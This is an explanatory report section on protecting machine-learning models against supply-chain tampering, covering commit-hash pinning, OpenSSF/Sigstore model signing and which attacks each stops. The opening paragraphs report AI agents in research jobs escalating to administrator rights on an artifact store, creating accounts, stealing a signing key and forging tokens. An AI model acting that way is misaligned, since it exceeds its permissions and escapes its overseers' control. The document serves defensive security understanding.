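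Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login, with limited permissions, to this Artifactory store. In late June, agents using that login exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights, then installed plugins that let them run commands on the store's server. During a cleanup in July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

The key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' login tokens had to be replaced as well as the passwords. Earlier agents had stolen the key and left a copy in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found the copy and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Canceling stolen tokens does not end an intruder's access if the company keeps the same signing key, because the intruder can sign new ones.

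Wiz, a cloud security company, had earlier found a weakness of this type at Hugging Face. Its researchers submitted a Space with malicious build instructions, which let them run code in the hub's environment. They then gained write access to a central container registry. Such access can let an attacker replace the images that other people's applications run from.

### Pinning to a commit hash

Users can protect themselves from later changes to what a model's name points to by pinning, which means requesting one exact version. Hugging Face repositories use Git, which identifies each commit by a hash, a 40-character string computed from the files and their history. For a large weights file, the repository stores a short text file containing a hash of the weights. Changing a single weight therefore changes the text file and the commit hash.

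Unless the user pins a version, a download program normally fetches "main", the repository's latest version. Pinning a label such as "v1.0" is only slightly better, because the owner can move it to another commit. RedDotRocket's *Silent Injection* therefore recommends specifying the full commit hash in the code that loads a model.

Suppose the housing company has pinned the university's tenancy model to a specific commit, and an attacker with a leaked token uploads malicious weights. The upload creates a new commit, but the company's servers still download the pinned one. If the university instead deletes its account and the attacker registers the name, the new repository doesn't contain the pinned commit, so the download fails. The attacker could recreate that commit by uploading the original files and history, but then the company would receive the original model.

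RedDotRocket describes pinned versions as "immune to upstream manipulation", which goes too far. The hub's servers select which files to send for a requested hash, so an intruder who controls those servers, or a mirror, could answer a request for the right hash with the wrong weights. Pinning prevents this only if the company's own program recomputes the files' fingerprints and compares them with the expected ones.

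Pinning also doesn't help if the chosen version was already malicious. If the repository disappears, the hash can't be used to recover the model, so a company that depends on a model should keep its own copy.

Pinning takes only one extra setting. RedDotRocket warns that an unpinned download is open to tampering at the source and leaves no way to audit changes. It also developed a check for Bandit, a code-checking tool, that flags these downloads.

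### How model signing works

A commit hash identifies a set of files but doesn't show who made them. Model signing adds that information. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common scheme that people at Google, HiddenLayer, Nvidia and other organisations developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Signing a model with Sigstore, a free signing service that supports the scheme, involves these steps:

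1. **Hash each file.** The signing tool computes a fingerprint of every file in the model's folder, including the settings and chat template.
2. **List the results.** The tool writes a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes this as a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. **Sign the list.** The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects a new signing key with that identity and expires within minutes. The tool signs the manifest with the key and can then throw the key away.
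4. **Record the signature.** Sigstore adds an entry to a public log that people can add to but not quietly edit. The entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was still valid.
5. **Verify before loading.** The user states whose signature to expect. The tool checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

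If someone changes one byte of the weights or adds a hidden instruction to the template, the file's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. With a hash such as SHA-256, finding a different file that matches would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. The tool also has to reject files that aren't listed in the manifest. Otherwise an attacker could leave the signed files alone and add a malicious Python file next to them.

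The server has to verify a model's files before loading them because a pickle payload runs during loading. It must also load the same files it checked. If it verified one download and then fetched the model again, it would recreate the gap between checking and loading that researchers found in diffusers.

A company that prefers not to record its private models in a public log can use the OpenSSF scheme with its own certificates or with an ordinary pair of keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking signatures.

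The hardest part is knowing whose signature to expect. A signature by "legal-models@university.example" is of little use if the housing company doesn't know the university's real signing address. The company could read the address on the model's hub page, but an attacker who has taken over the account can edit that page. Josefsson (2026), in a message to a security mailing list, complains that newer signing tools have "given up on solving" the distribution of public keys, which the older system PGP at least tried to address. Sigstore replaces long-lived keys with login identities, which are easier to recognise, but users still have to learn the right identity from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

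Sigstore's log helps mainly after something has gone wrong. If a thief uses a university's login to sign a malicious model, the university can find the entry in the log. Josefsson is not concerned about Sigstore's reliance on one central log, because outside monitors can watch it for misconduct. But this requires someone to check the log, and a small research group may never do so.

### Which failures a signature would stop

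The table compares how pinning and signing handle the failures described so far. It assumes the user either pinned a good version before the attack, or knows the right signer and verifies the files before loading them.

| Failure | Pinned commit hash | Signature from the expected publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Thief uploads new files with a leaked hub token | Stops it | Stops it, unless the thief can also sign as the publisher |
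| Stranger registers an abandoned account name | Stops it | Stops it |
| Intruder alters files on a hub or mirror | Stops it only if the user recomputes the hashes | Stops it |
| Hijacked conversion bot proposes altered weights | Stops it until the user moves to the new version | Stops it, unless the owner accepts and signs the weights |
| Intruder swaps a model in an internal registry | Stops it only if the servers recompute the hashes | Stops it, if the servers verify the model |
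| Attacker publishes a malicious model under a new account | No protection | Stops only an impostor of a known signer |
| Publisher unknowingly releases backdoored weights | No protection | No protection |

A signature protects best when someone who steals a hub token can't also sign. If an upload script holds both the token and the signing key, anyone who steals the script's secrets gets both. Sigstore's short-lived keys reduce this risk, but an automated job that can log in and sign without a person is still a target.

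Signatures would mostly not have affected the criminal campaigns in the case reports, because the attackers used their own accounts and did not need to alter anyone else's files. Mir2k could have signed its GGUF models, and the signature would have correctly shown that Mir2k published them. A user who wanted OpenAI's Privacy Filter and insisted on OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake repository. But its victims followed instructions to run a script, and someone willing to do that would probably not have verified a signature first.

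A signature also stays valid after a model turns out to be harmful. If the university signs a checkpoint in March and discovers a backdoor in June, the March signature still verifies. An intruder who controlled a mirror could keep serving the March checkpoint, which would pass every check. Users need a separate, current list of withdrawn models, and the publisher should sign that list too so that an intruder can't remove entries.

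Even legitimate changes to a model invalidate its signature. Fine-tuning and conversion to GGUF both produce new files, so Alibaba's signature on a Qwen model would not cover its many derivatives. Whoever makes the new version has to sign it, and can include the parent model's hash in the signed record. A company could then trace its own fine-tuned checkpoint back to a withdrawn original.

Internal registries are a good place to do this because one company controls every step. The housing company could verify the university's signature on import, review the model and sign the approved copy with its own key. Its servers would then accept only models with the company's signature. An intruder with write access to the registry could delete a model or restore an older approved one, but could not get the servers to accept a new one. The company must keep the signing key outside the registry, or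 an intruder could sign a replacement, as the agents at OpenAI made their own login tokens.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that its partners have built the scheme into Google's Kaggle. A hub can support signing even if most of its uploaders don't sign. Signing is easier for a large company with its own catalogue, because users already know who the publisher is and the company has staff to look after its keys.

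The signing software is usable but young. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs or verifies a model with one command. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, was still labeled "alpha", which developers normally use for software that may change substantially.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), industry guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out separate roles for model producers and consumers, and describes maturity levels so that an organisation can adopt signing in stages. Its longer-term aim is a tamper-proof record of a model's history, which would need signatures from fine-tuners and converters as well as the original developer.

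Signatures are easier to count than signature checks, because a user can verify a model without leaving a public trace. Verification also takes more effort than pinning, because the user needs another tool and has to know who should have signed the model. Most users will probably check signatures only if their loading library does it for them and refuses a model that fails. A check on the hub's web page would be simpler to provide, but it would fail if an intruder controlled the hub, which is when users need it most.
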